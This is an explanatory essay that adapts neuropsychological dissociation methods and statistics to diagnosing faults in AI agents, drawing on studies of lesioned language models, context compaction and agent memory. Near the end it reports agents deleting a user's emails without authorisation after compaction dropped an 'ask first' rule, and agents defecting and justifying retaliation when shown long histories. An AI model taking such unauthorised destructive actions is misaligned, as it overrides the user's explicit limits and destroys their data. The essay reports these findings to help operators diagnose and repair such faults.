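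Karl Lashley had described something similar in rats by 1930. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, regardless of location, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, but the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%.

An agent's tasks also differ in difficulty. Recalling a detail from 40 steps ago is probably harder for most agents than answering in a requested format. If someone cuts the agent's reasoning budget, it may fail at recall but still format its answers correctly, even though the stored details are intact. Choosing two tasks on which the healthy agent scores equally well doesn't remove the problem, because the scores may fall at different rates when the agent has fewer resources.

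If damage to the temporal lobes leaves a patient unable to tell things apart by sight but still able to do so by touch, the visual ability might simply be more vulnerable to damage. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient with the opposite pattern. If damage elsewhere in the brain has left that patient able to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, greater vulnerability can't explain both cases.

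The best-known pair of patients had opposite problems with memory. After surgeons removed parts of both his medial temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new word pairs normally.

In the 1960s most researchers believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM fitted that theory, since he could have lost only the later stage. KF did not, and when Shallice first heard about him, he said such a patient was theoretically impossible. KF's case moved opinion towards a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store that digit-span tests measure.

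A single dissociation can be strong evidence when it runs in the unexpected direction. KF's scores damaged the leading theory because the theory had ruled them out. Chater makes the same general point about patients who read whole words fairly well but can't read made-up ones, a pattern that some network models of reading have trouble reproducing. An agent that recalls details from 40 steps ago but can't follow a one-line formatting rule would be similarly surprising. A difference in task difficulty would be a poor explanation, so the operator could take that one case more seriously than its reverse.

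Operators can also test the difficulty explanation directly, which clinicians can't. They can weaken a healthy copy in a general way, for instance by shrinking its reasoning budget in steps, and record both scores at each step. If the copy passes through the same pair of scores as the affected agent, a general loss is enough to explain the dissociation. This test is a proposal. A poor match would rule out only the kind of weakening they tried.

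### How one cause can produce two opposite patterns

Opposite dissociations in two patients can come from different amounts of the same damage. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, describe two hypothetical patients who differ only in how much of one mental resource they have left. The first has 75% and the second has 30%. On task A, performance falls in proportion to the resource, so they score 75 and 30. On task C, performance barely changes until about 30% of the resource has gone and then collapses, so they might score 98 and 10. The first patient does better on C than on A, and the second shows the reverse.

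You can recognize this case because the first patient does better than the second on both tasks. Shallice therefore also requires a cross-over, in which the first patient does significantly better than the second on one task and significantly worse on the other. If losing more of a single resource never improves performance, differences in that resource can't produce a cross-over, because the patient with less of it could never do better on either task.

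A cross-over still leaves other explanations open. Both tasks might use the same two components but depend on them to different degrees, so that partial damage to one component hurts the first task more and partial damage to the other hurts the second more. Shallice also describes two patients with blind spots. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. Nobody would conclude that people have separate visual systems for 9 and 15 degrees. Similarly, one agent might lose details from the start of its context and another from the middle. That would be a double dissociation between two positions in the context, but it would be odd to infer two kinds of memory from it.

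### Testing whether a difference is larger than normal

Clinicians used to identify a classical dissociation by checking whether one score fell below a cut-off and the other did not, so two almost identical scores could qualify if they fell on either side of it. John Crawford and colleagues proposed that a case must show a deficit on task X and also a larger difference between its scores on X and Y than controls show. For a classical dissociation, the score on Y must also be in the normal range.

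Crawford and colleagues then tested the criteria on simulated cases whose true condition they knew. The older criteria produced many false dissociations in healthy controls and had a very high error rate for simulated patients who were equally impaired on both tasks. The new criteria kept the error rate low for the controls and acceptable for the patients, even when the control scores didn't follow a normal distribution.

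If a patient's true ability is exactly at the cut-off on both tasks and the measurement errors are independent, each score has a 50% chance of falling below the cut-off, so exactly one of them will do so half the time. Under the older rule, half of all such patients would seem to have a dissociation, even though their two abilities are equally impaired.

Applying the first criterion requires a test for one score against a small group of controls. For an agent, the controls might be earlier builds, meaning earlier released combinations of model and harness. The Crawford–Howell test uses

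*t* = (*x* − *x̄*) / (*s*√((*n* + 1)/*n*)), with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom.

Here *x* is the case's score, and *x̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the *n* controls' scores. The square root is needed because the controls' mean is an estimate, so the difference between a new score and the mean of *n* others has 1 + 1/*n* times the variance of a single score.

Suppose that ten earlier builds scored an average of 90 on a memory test, with a standard deviation of 4, and the suspect build scores 78. Then *t* = −12 / (4 × 1.049) ≈ −2.86, with 9 degrees of freedom. About 0.9% of builds from the same population would score that low. Dividing by 4 alone and using the normal curve would give 0.13%, which makes the score look about seven times rarer than it is.

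The test assumes that the ten builds are independent draws from one population, but real builds share parts and often improve over time. If the scores had risen steadily from 84 to 96, a new build should be compared with the recent ones, because the average of 90 would be too low a baseline.

The second criterion needs the same calculation for the difference between tasks. Continuing the example, say the ten builds average 92 on an instruction-following test, again with a standard deviation of 4, and the suspect build scores 88. That score is unremarkable (*t* ≈ −0.95), so the older criteria would report a classical dissociation. The suspect build's memory score is 10 points below its instruction-following score, compared with an average gap of 2 points for the controls. Whether the extra 8 points are unusual depends on the correlation *r* between the tasks, because the standard deviation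 of the differences is

*s*_D = √(*s*_X² + *s*_Y² − 2*r s*_X *s*_Y).

If the scores are uncorrelated across builds, *s*_D is 5.66 and *t* is −1.35, which is not unusual. If the correlation is 0.8, *s*_D is 2.53 and *t* is −3.02, with a two-sided *p* of about 0.015. The operator can calculate the difference between the two scores for each build and apply the Crawford–Howell test to those ten differences. When the two tests use different scales, the scores need standardising first, and Crawford and Garthwaite published a separate test for that case.

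Bates and colleagues checked how much the correlation between two measures matters, using data from a hospital in Rome where 204 patients had taken language tests and 146 had taken tests for neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. The four pairs of measures had correlations from 0.21 to 0.84. Ignoring the correlation could leave many dissociated patients undetected, especially when the two measures were closely related, and it also changed which patients counted as dissociated.

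They warn against relying on healthy controls who hardly ever make mistakes, because scores near 100% show little about how performance on each task falls as ability declines. This is a problem for operators, whose earlier builds may all have passed nearly every test. Operators could learn more by using deliberately weakened copies as the comparison group, or by using harder tests.

### Runs of one agent and differences between builds

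An operator who lacks ten comparable builds may still have one unaffected copy. Both agents can then attempt each task many times. The following numbers are invented:

| Task | Unaffected copy | Affected agent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96/100 | 62/100 | 0.34 |
| Instruction following | 95/100 | 93/100 | 0.02 |

The evidence for a dissociation is the difference between the two drops, 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.32. Each success rate *p* from *n* independent runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Adding the four variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.062. The difference is therefore about 5.1 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.20 to 0.44.

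A fall from 96% may not be comparable in every sense with a fall from 95%, so the calculation is worth repeating on another scale. With log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the difference between the drops is about 2.9 standard errors from zero, so the dissociation still holds, though the evidence for it is weaker. If the difference had disappeared, the dissociation would have depended on the choice to measure in percentages.

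These data also don't show that instruction following is completely intact. The 95% interval for its drop runs from about −5 to +9 percentage points, so "spared" here means that any loss is probably below 9 points. The formula assumes 100 independent runs. If the operator ran ten tasks ten times each, results from the same task would tend to be similar, and the true standard error could be much larger.

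Comparing an agent with other builds and comparing repeated runs support different conclusions. In work on patients, Bates and colleagues distinguish the variation that appears when the same person retakes a test from the variation caused by real differences between people. Repeated runs of an agent measure only the retest variation. They can show that the agent differs from the copy it is compared with on these tasks, but not that the difference is larger than the usual differences between builds.

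Suppose a new build scores 87% over 10,000 independent runs and one earlier build scores 90% over another 10,000. The gap is more than six standard errors, so the new build is almost certainly worse than the earlier one. But if builds normally vary with a standard deviation of 4 points around a mean of 90, the Crawford–Howell *t* for the new build is only −0.72, which is well within the normal variation between builds.

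When the two agents differ only in their history, variation between builds doesn't matter, and enough runs of each can show whether the history lowered the score on the tasks tested. When the operator suspects an update caused the damage, repeated runs show whether performance has changed, and comparison with other builds shows whether such a change is unusual.

### Double dissociations in networks without modules

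Neuropsychologists have often taken a double dissociation as evidence that each task relies on a separate component, or module, of the mind. Critics of this inference trained artificial neural networks on two tasks without giving them a separate part for each, and then damaged the networks.

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. It had to copy a string of eight bits, except that when the first four were all 1s or all 0s it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 followed the exception. Different kinds of damage had opposite effects:

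| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one input link | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another input link | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows show a double dissociation with a clear cross-over, each produced by the loss of one connection. Bullinaria and Chater were cautious about this result because individual connections had far more influence in their tiny network than they would in a brain, and a connection whose loss causes errors on one rule need not perform any recognisable function on its own. They also found that letting a small network relearn after the damage could create, remove or reverse a dissociation. An agent that writes itself notes after an incident could change its test results in a similar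 way, so it makes sense to test a frozen copy from before it could adapt.

Larger networks gave less support to the critics. In Bullinaria's *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, a network with 100 hidden units was trained on regular and irregular items, some 20 times more often than others. With regularity and frequency controlled, damage produced only single dissociations, and the regular or frequent items survived longest. The double dissociations seen in small networks became single ones as the networks grew. Opposite patterns appeared when Bullinaria compared frequent irregular items with rare regular ones, whose curves crossed as the damage increased. But this was the resource artefact again, since the two patterns came from different amounts of the same damage.

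Random damage can occasionally produce both patterns even in a fairly large network. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute this to the two tails of a bell curve. Davies reports a later experiment in which Plunkett and Bandelow trained one network to form plurals and past tenses. They damaged copies of it 13,720 times, removing a random 1% of the connections each time. Under their strictest definition, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one did the reverse.

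Two copies picked at random would form that double dissociation only about 1.3 times in a million, but someone who searched all 13,720 copies would find it. An operator who looks through hundreds of incidents for two striking opposites has the same problem, and should report how many cases they searched. The lopsided count is also informative, because one shared system tends to fail much more often in one direction, whereas separate systems could fail about equally often in both.

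Other networks produced opposite deficits more systematically. Plaut damaged a model that read words through their meaning. Removing 20% of the connections leading from the letters severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections that refined the meaning harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. Both kinds of word used every connection, but they depended on the two groups of connections to different degrees. Kello and colleagues produced opposite deficits by changing one setting, which multiplied the signals reaching the hidden units. At low values their network handled new items better than exceptions, and at high values it did the opposite. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a single system for regular and irregular verbs in which two kinds of damage during learning produced opposite deficits.

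Davies accepts all this and argues that it defeats a claim few neuropsychologists make. They don't deduce modules from a double dissociation with logical certainty. They compare possible explanations and choose the best, as other scientists do. In Bayesian terms, a double dissociation favours a theory with two systems only to the extent that it is more likely under that theory than under a theory with one:

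odds after the result = odds before × P(result | two systems) / P(result | one system).

Plunkett and Bandelow's figure of 1.3 in a million is an estimate of the ratio's denominator for one network and one kind of damage. Estimating the numerator would take a matching experiment on a network with two routes. Even a ratio well above one might not be enough to infer two systems if other evidence strongly favoured a single system.

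Davies argues that the location of the damage can also strengthen the case for separate systems, and Teuber's original definition required the two patients to have injuries in different places. Operators can often get equivalent information from a change log. If the agent with the memory deficit had a new retrieval tool and the agent with the opposite pattern had a new system prompt, two separate faults become more plausible.

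Clinical inference also assumes that all healthy people have the same basic mental architecture, which is true of identical copies of an agent. It further assumes that damage removes components and never adds new ones. This is much less safe to assume for an agent, because its history can add a false note or a hostile instruction. A low memory score may then come from something extra in the context, even though the agent's ability to recall is intact.

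### What deliberate damage does to language models

The older networks were small and built for one purpose. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began damaging general-purpose language models and comparing the results with aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. They needed a test without speech or pictures, so *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapted a short clinical test. The tested model writes five short passages, answers five questions about words and five about sentences, and repeats five items exactly. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash checks each passage for 19 features, such as missing function words, invented words and repetition.

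Even specialists find the passages difficult to score. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.286 between human experts and 0.255 between the automated scorer and the experts' majority view, with common features weighted more heavily. The scorer therefore agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, but both levels of agreement are low. A label on a single answer is weak evidence, and any bias in the scorer can still distort averages over thousands of answers.

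In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) applied the battery to 112,426 answers from five damaged models with about a billion weights each. In each test, they zeroed some or all of the weights in one component of one layer. Some of these components belonged to attention, which carries information between positions in a text, and others to the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

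Damage to the feed-forward and attention mechanisms caused symptoms about equally often, with at least one symptom in 59.4% and 56.8% of answers respectively, but the kinds of symptom differed. Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and on features that resemble sound errors. The two symptom profiles were 3.7 percentage points apart (interval 2.5 to 5.7), rising to 8.1 points when the component was removed completely. Differences between components of the same mechanism were less certain.

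The position of the damage also mattered. Several symptoms involving grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, and fluency problems peaked when the damage was around 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. These differences are real, but they are averages over many answers, and a gap of a few points is far too small to locate a fault from a handful of transcripts. Locating a fault may be even harder in the larger models behind commercial agents. In a model with 7 billion weights, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

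The damaged models resembled patients only loosely. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 human texts in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the models' answers, and word-finding trouble appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the answers. The models got stuck in repetition more often, in 43.4% of answers compared with 10.9% of human texts. Symptoms also clustered differently. In a smaller sample labelled by specialists, 50 of 306 human texts matched the template for a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 texts from models. An operator therefore shouldn't expect an agent to show the usual set of symptoms of a clinical syndrome.

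*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to produce particular aphasia syndromes in language models. The researchers searched for sets of attention heads, small units within the attention mechanism, whose removal made a model retell Cinderella like a patient with general aphasia, Broca's aphasia (halting speech with broken grammar) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). They tested 11 models on two storytelling or explaining tasks, and a classifier trained partly on patients' speech classified 54 of the 66 attempts as successful.

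Those successes didn't generalise to other prompts, where only 1 of 184 answers from the models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like damage showed the intended type. The damage did impair the models more broadly, and they got a median of 4 out of 15 short questions right, down from 8.5. The two kinds of lesion also shared many heads, with a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion also appearing in the other. The search had found damage that made one answer look like the intended type. An operator who finds a dissociation on one set of tasks should check that it holds on new tasks before naming the lost ability.

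A second method did carry over to new prompts. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's internal activations when it read patients' speech and when it read healthy speech, then added that difference to the activations while the model wrote. At least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of the 76 answers steered towards Broca's and 13 of the 77 steered towards Wernicke's. At least one recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of the answers steered towards Wernicke's and 9 of those steered towards Broca's. This is a clear cross-over, yet the two added directions were very similar, with a cosine of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. Two mostly identical interventions can therefore produce opposite patterns because of the small part in which they differ.

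In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) asked whether a damaged model has difficulty with the same items as aphasic patients. They added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and compared how it and 88 patients named 175 pictures. Because the model produces text without assembling speech sounds, they predicted that it would match patients on errors of meaning but not on two kinds of error involving sound.

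For six of the eight response categories, patients and the model tended to give that type of response to the same pictures, with rank correlations from about 0.32 to 0.50. The two sound-related categories had correlations of 0.11 and 0.08, which could be chance. This fits the prediction, though the group already knew from earlier work that the model did not produce one of those error types at rates comparable with patients'. When naming failed, the model's most common error for a picture never matched the patients', excluding pictures where they gave no answer.

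The evidence that the categories truly separate is weaker than it first seems. Crawford's second criterion guards against inferring a difference between two categories just because one result is significant and the other isn't. The 95% interval for semantic errors (0.17 to 0.46) overlaps the one for word substitutions based on sound (−0.04 to 0.26). Yang and colleagues did find a clear gap between the averages of the two groups of categories, but they calculated its uncertainty from 50 repetitions with different random noise. The repetitions show that the result is stable for these 175 pictures, but not how much it would change with other pictures.

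None of these experiments closely resembles a typical agent incident, because ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights. They are more relevant to a botched model update or a serving fault that corrupts the model's calculations. For other incidents, they mainly show that a symptom is a poor guide to what has gone wrong inside a language model, even when researchers know exactly what they damaged.

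### Choosing a repair

Operators can reply that they only need to know what to fix, not the model's architecture. A dissociation may be good enough to identify what needs fixing.

The experiments without modules partly support this reply, because in each one the opposite patterns correctly suggest that the two cases need different treatment. In Plaut's network, the two deficits came from different groups of connections, so each would need its own repair, whether or not those groups count as modules. In Bullinaria and Chater's small network, restoring the missing link would fix the problem even though the link had no function of its own. Kello's network would need the same setting turned up in one case and down in the other.

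The reply fails for resource artefacts, because two agents that have lost different amounts of the same resource may show opposite patterns and still need the same repair. An operator who skipped the cross-over check could rebuild one agent's memory system and rewrite the other's instructions when both had too small a reasoning budget.

The reply is most convincing when the suspected fault is in the harness. An agent's memory file, retrieval tool and system prompt are separate components, and an operator can replace any of them alone. If a dissociation suggests that one of them is faulty, that explanation is initially more plausible than one involving a supposed memory module inside the model, where functions overlap.

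A change that removes the symptom may not be a repair. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes an attempt to reverse lesions by removing the associated direction from the model's activations. In 53 of 54 cases the answer no longer resembled the targeted aphasia, but 52 of those answers were scrambled text. Removing a random direction eliminated the targeted pattern almost as often, in 50 or 51 cases. Almost any disturbance pushed the model out of that pattern, but very few restored normal language.

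A proposed repair therefore needs its own test on both tasks, along with a sham version. Returning to the agent whose memory score fell to 62%, suppose the operator suspects that its memory file is corrupt. A useful set of results, again invented, would be:

| Change to the affected agent | Memory | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 93% |
| Correct memory file restored | 94% | 94% |
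| Irrelevant file of the same length | 63% | 92% |
| Larger reasoning budget | 66% | 94% |

Here the correct file restores memory without changing instruction following, while the sham file and a general boost have little effect. The operator can keep the repair without knowing how the model stores or retrieves information. Researchers have not yet validated this procedure on real incidents.

The last row would matter most if the larger budget alone had raised the memory score to 94%. That could mean the agent had been short of reasoning all along, or that it used the extra reasoning to work around a bad file by searching for the facts elsewhere. To tell which, the operator could give the larger budget to a copy that can't reach any other source of the facts. If that copy still fails, the file needs fixing.

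## Testing memory

When an agent seems to have forgotten something, the information may be gone, it may be somewhere the agent didn't look, or it may be in the agent's context but have no effect on what the agent does. Each fault needs a different repair, so an operator has to work out where the information should have come from and whether it was still there when the agent acted.

### Where an agent keeps information

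The weights hold general knowledge from training, such as how a programming language works, which may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. An agent that uses a software library's outdated function names may be relying on its weights even though its context contains the current documentation. The operator can check what the weights supply by questioning a copy of the model that has an empty context.

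The context holds everything the model reads at one step. The harness can remove text from it by cutting off the oldest turns or replacing old tool results with a placeholder. Text that stays may still have too little effect. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models underuse information in the middle of a long context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that compaction deletes from rules that agents follow less as a conversation grows. Other researchers attribute this decline to diluted attention. The behaviour can look the same in both cases, but the rule is still in the context only in the second.

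Compaction summaries can omit information or change its meaning. Once the harness discards the original text, the summary is the only record of it available for later steps and later summaries.

Memory files and databases are stored outside the context and remain available in new sessions. An agent can fail to save an item, save it incorrectly, never look it up, or retrieve the wrong entry.

An agent with a complete record of its history may not use it. Salle and colleagues had the harness save the full history to a file before each compaction and give the file's location in the summary. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce machine-learning papers, agents scored no better with the file than with an ordinary summary. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with the file (about 0.24) than without it (0.38), though the drop could be chance because the test used three papers with two runs each. An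 operator needs to check the log to see whether the agent opened the file.

### From free recall to recognition

Clinicians use a standard test to separate information a patient never stored from information the patient can't retrieve. The clinician reads out a list of words, waits, and asks the patient to repeat as many as possible (free recall). The clinician then gives cues, such as a reminder that some of the words were animals (cued recall). Finally, the clinician mixes the old words with new ones and asks which were on the list (recognition). A patient who recalls few words but recognises nearly all of them probably stored them and has trouble retrieving them. A patient who also fails to recognise them probably never stored them or has since lost them.

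This inference isn't conclusive. Recognition is usually easier than recall, so a faint memory may be enough only for recognition. The same resource artefact weakens other single dissociations.

An operator has an advantage over the clinician because they can read the agent's context and see whether the information is there. The following sequence adapts the clinical one. It is a proposal, although researchers have tried some of its steps separately. It starts from copies of the agent restored to the moment just before the failure. Suppose that the agent deleted emails after the user had told it to ask first:

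1. Search the context that the harness actually sent to the model for the instruction, in any wording. If it is missing, search earlier contexts to find the step where it disappeared, and check the memory files.
2. Ask an open question, such as "Which of the user's instructions still apply?"
3. Ask with a cue, such as "Did the user say anything about deleting email?"
4. Offer alternatives, for example that the user allowed all deletions, required approval, allowed only newsletters to go, or gave no instruction.
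5. Put the original instruction back near the end of the context and rerun the task. Give other copies an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

Each question should go to a fresh copy of the agent, because asking about deletion reminds the agent of the topic and its answer becomes part of the context. The results are rates over repeated runs.

| In the context? | Open question | Cue | Alternatives | Rerun with item restored | Likely explanation |
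|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Fails | Fails | Chance | Failure stops | The item never reached the context, or something removed it |
| No | Fails | Fails | Chance | Failure continues | The item is missing, but restoring it isn't enough |
| No | Passes | Passes | Passes | Either | The agent inferred the item or found it elsewhere |
| Yes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Failure stops | The agent has the item but doesn't retrieve it unprompted |
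| Yes | Fails | Fails | Chance | Failure stops | The model can't use the item in that form or position |
| Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Failure continues | Memory is probably not the cause |
| In a false version | Gives the false version | Gives the false version | Picks the false version | Failure stops after correction | The agent is acting on a false memory |

The chance level in the fourth step should be measured by asking the same question of a copy whose history never contained the instruction, because an agent that never received it might still pick "required approval" as the sensible answer. A score well below that copy's can also be informative, since Schulz and Scheuber note that people rarely score far below chance on a two-option test without knowing the answers.

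Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a similar correction into their measure of how well users' rules survive compaction. They gave a model a question with two possible answers, only one of which complied with the rule, and calculated

effective retention = (*c*_compacted − *c*_none) / (*c*_restated − *c*_none).

Here *c* is the share of compliant answers. The subscripts stand for a history that contained the rule before compaction, a full history that never contained it, and a compacted history with the rule added at the end. Suppose these shares are 69%, 60% and 96%. The effective retention is then 9/36, so only a quarter of the rule's effect survived, even though 69% of answers complied after compaction. This question mixes memory with compliance because it asks what the model would do. To test recognition alone, an operator should ask what the user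 said.

### What compaction removes

Wang and colleagues inserted rules into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and had a range of systems compact them. On average, the systems kept only 17% of the rules. Retention was much higher in short conversations, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set. The researchers wrote the inserted rules and placed them in unrelated text, which might have made them easy to discard. But no system kept more than 28.6% of 126 rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

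Salle and colleagues found a similar loss in agents doing long programming tasks. The agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet, or deriving their solution from the original or wrapping it around the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. These figures come from only two programs, but compaction also tended to drop such rules in real user sessions, where it lost instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

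This loss barely showed in the agents' scores. Compacting earlier made no measurable difference to task performance for the two models that had million-token context windows and compacted regularly. Salle and colleagues note that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule may exist only in the conversation. A normal success rate therefore doesn't show that an agent's memory is intact.

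Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how compaction affects an agent's next actions by restarting agents from 590 compactions in AppWorld, the simulated collection of apps. At each compaction, some copies of the agent received the new summary and the latest turn. Others received the previous summary, if there was one, and the full text of everything since. The experiment therefore compared more compaction with less, and the second group didn't always have the complete history. The copies produced 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each.

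The first action taken by agents with the new summary failed or was blocked about 11 percentage points more often. These agents were also about 3 points more likely to repeat an earlier call, and this gap widened at the second action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that nobody measured whether the restored states matched the original ones. The researchers had rebuilt the states by repeating the recorded actions, so a mismatch between the two groups could account for some of the difference.

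A separate test sampled the agent's next action 24 times under different versions of its history. Min and colleagues compared the resulting distributions using total variation distance,

*d*(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|,

where *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the probabilities of action *a* under the two versions. The distance is 0 for identical behaviour and 1 when the two versions have no actions in common. After a correction for sampling noise, the distances from behaviour with the full history were:

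| Treatment of the recent history | Distance |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word after the previous summary | 0.149 |
| Merged into a new summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

By this measure, the new summary recovered about 40% of what the agent would have gained from reading the recent history in full.

Missing facts can't be the whole explanation. Min and colleagues also tested the last decision in each run, when the agent should declare the task finished. Under the tightest limit, about 2,000 tokens, agents with a summary did so in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for agents with the full history. Agents with only the most recent turns did so in 77.2%, even though they had lost most of the earlier facts. The researchers say their experiments don't fully separate three possible causes: the summary omitted information, it misrepresented progress, or the agent made poor use of what it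 kept. Asking copies of the agent whether the task was finished, first as an open question and then with a choice of answers, would help distinguish these causes.

A follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ran agents to the end of the task from just before and just after each of 197 compactions, nine times each. Of these compactions, 151 added steps, but only 12 added more than five. Only 11 cut the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Of the 67 compactions in runs that had failed, 43 left the success rate unchanged, which supports the earlier warning against blaming a compaction just because it appears in a failed run.

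One of the harmful summaries came from a task to add up the payments a user had received from coworkers since a certain date. The agent had found 36 payments totalling 1,676 but hadn't yet checked which senders were coworkers. The summary omitted the coworker condition and included an instruction to use 1,676 as the answer. In all three continuations from the original context, the agent checked the senders and gave the correct total of 786. In two of the three continuations from the summary, it submitted 1,676. When a revised compaction prompt required the summary to keep every condition of the task, the agent succeeded in all three new continuations.

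In another case, the summary recorded that the agent had read the instructions for logging in to two apps but left out the details the agent needed. The agent reread the instructions and still finished the task, taking five more steps on average. Losing information that an agent can look up again tends to slow it down, but the agent may be unable to recover a condition that appears only in the user's request.

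Investigators need the summary the agent received. For seven harmful compactions, Min and colleagues had the same model write new summaries with the same prompt, and in three cases the fault did not return. An operator who keeps only the original conversation and generates a new summary may wrongly conclude that compaction did not cause the fault.

These experiments used much smaller contexts than most deployed agents have. The follow-up compacted AppWorld histories at 4,096 tokens, whereas Salle and colleagues did so at 160,000 or more. The rates could differ a lot at that scale, but the method of restarting the agent with and without the summary should still work.

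### False memories

An agent can also remember something that never happened. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) analyzes Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes an explanation after each failed attempt and reads it before the next, using existing logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. In 16 of the 50 tasks with at least one explanation, half or more of the later explanations nearly duplicated an earlier one. None of the 121 explanations from those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 explanations were about a tomato and a microwave.

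Asking this agent about its task might not expose the problem, because it could confidently repeat what it had written. The operator has to compare its answer with the task description and the log.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, though they had taken seven and eight attempts in the original logs. This suggests that the stored explanations had hindered it. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, which the researchers attribute to a lack of ability.

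That second conclusion is doubtful. The original logs list ten of those 14 tasks as solved in fewer than ten attempts with the supposedly harmful memory, one of them in two attempts, but the summary of the results counts none of the 16 as solved. The logs may have paired some memories with the wrong tasks, which could explain both these inconsistencies and the 0 out of 121. This is worth checking before relying on either figure.

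The model is also several years old. With GPT-4o mini, every explanation named the right object, although the agent still solved only two of the 16 tasks. False memories this obvious are probably rarer in current agents, but subtler ones could be harder to notice. The experiment's method is its most useful part for operators, because wiping the memory and rerunning the task takes little effort and directly tests whether the notes do harm.

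As a repair, Dixit and colleagues gave the agent facts taken automatically from the log, such as an action and the simulator's reply that nothing had happened. The share of explanations naming the right object rose to 86%, and the average rate of near-duplicates fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, so accurate notes did not fix whatever else was wrong.

### History that changes behaviour without any forgetting

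An agent may remember everything correctly and behave worse because of it. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in four games in which players do better together by cooperating but can gain in the short term by defecting. Matches could last up to 500 rounds, and the study varied how many past rounds the players could see. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80.

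A recall test would be misleading here. The agent with 80 rounds in its context could answer more questions about the past than the agent with two, yet it cooperated much less. Much of the cooperation returned when the researchers swapped in the invented cooperative rounds described earlier without changing the length of the history, so it was the content of the record that mattered.

In *The Memory Curse*, written reasoning often made the problem worse. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned in writing and 100% of the time when it gave only its decision. Liu and colleagues suggest that models use the extra space to list past betrayals, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

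*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found a related effect in long sequences of simple steps. Models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes, and this affected larger models too. Here, letting the model think before answering reduced the problem. Extra reasoning can therefore help or hurt depending on the kind of accumulated history, so an operator shouldn't treat it as a general remedy.

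An operator can detect either effect with the healed and length-matched histories described earlier. A shorter history can also restore normal behaviour, so compaction may sometimes help an agent by removing a record that was misleading it.

### Rules the agent can repeat but doesn't follow

After an agent reportedly deleted a user's emails, Wang and colleagues tested how much restoring a lost rule would help. They asked a GPT-OSS-120B agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions.

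| Condition | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

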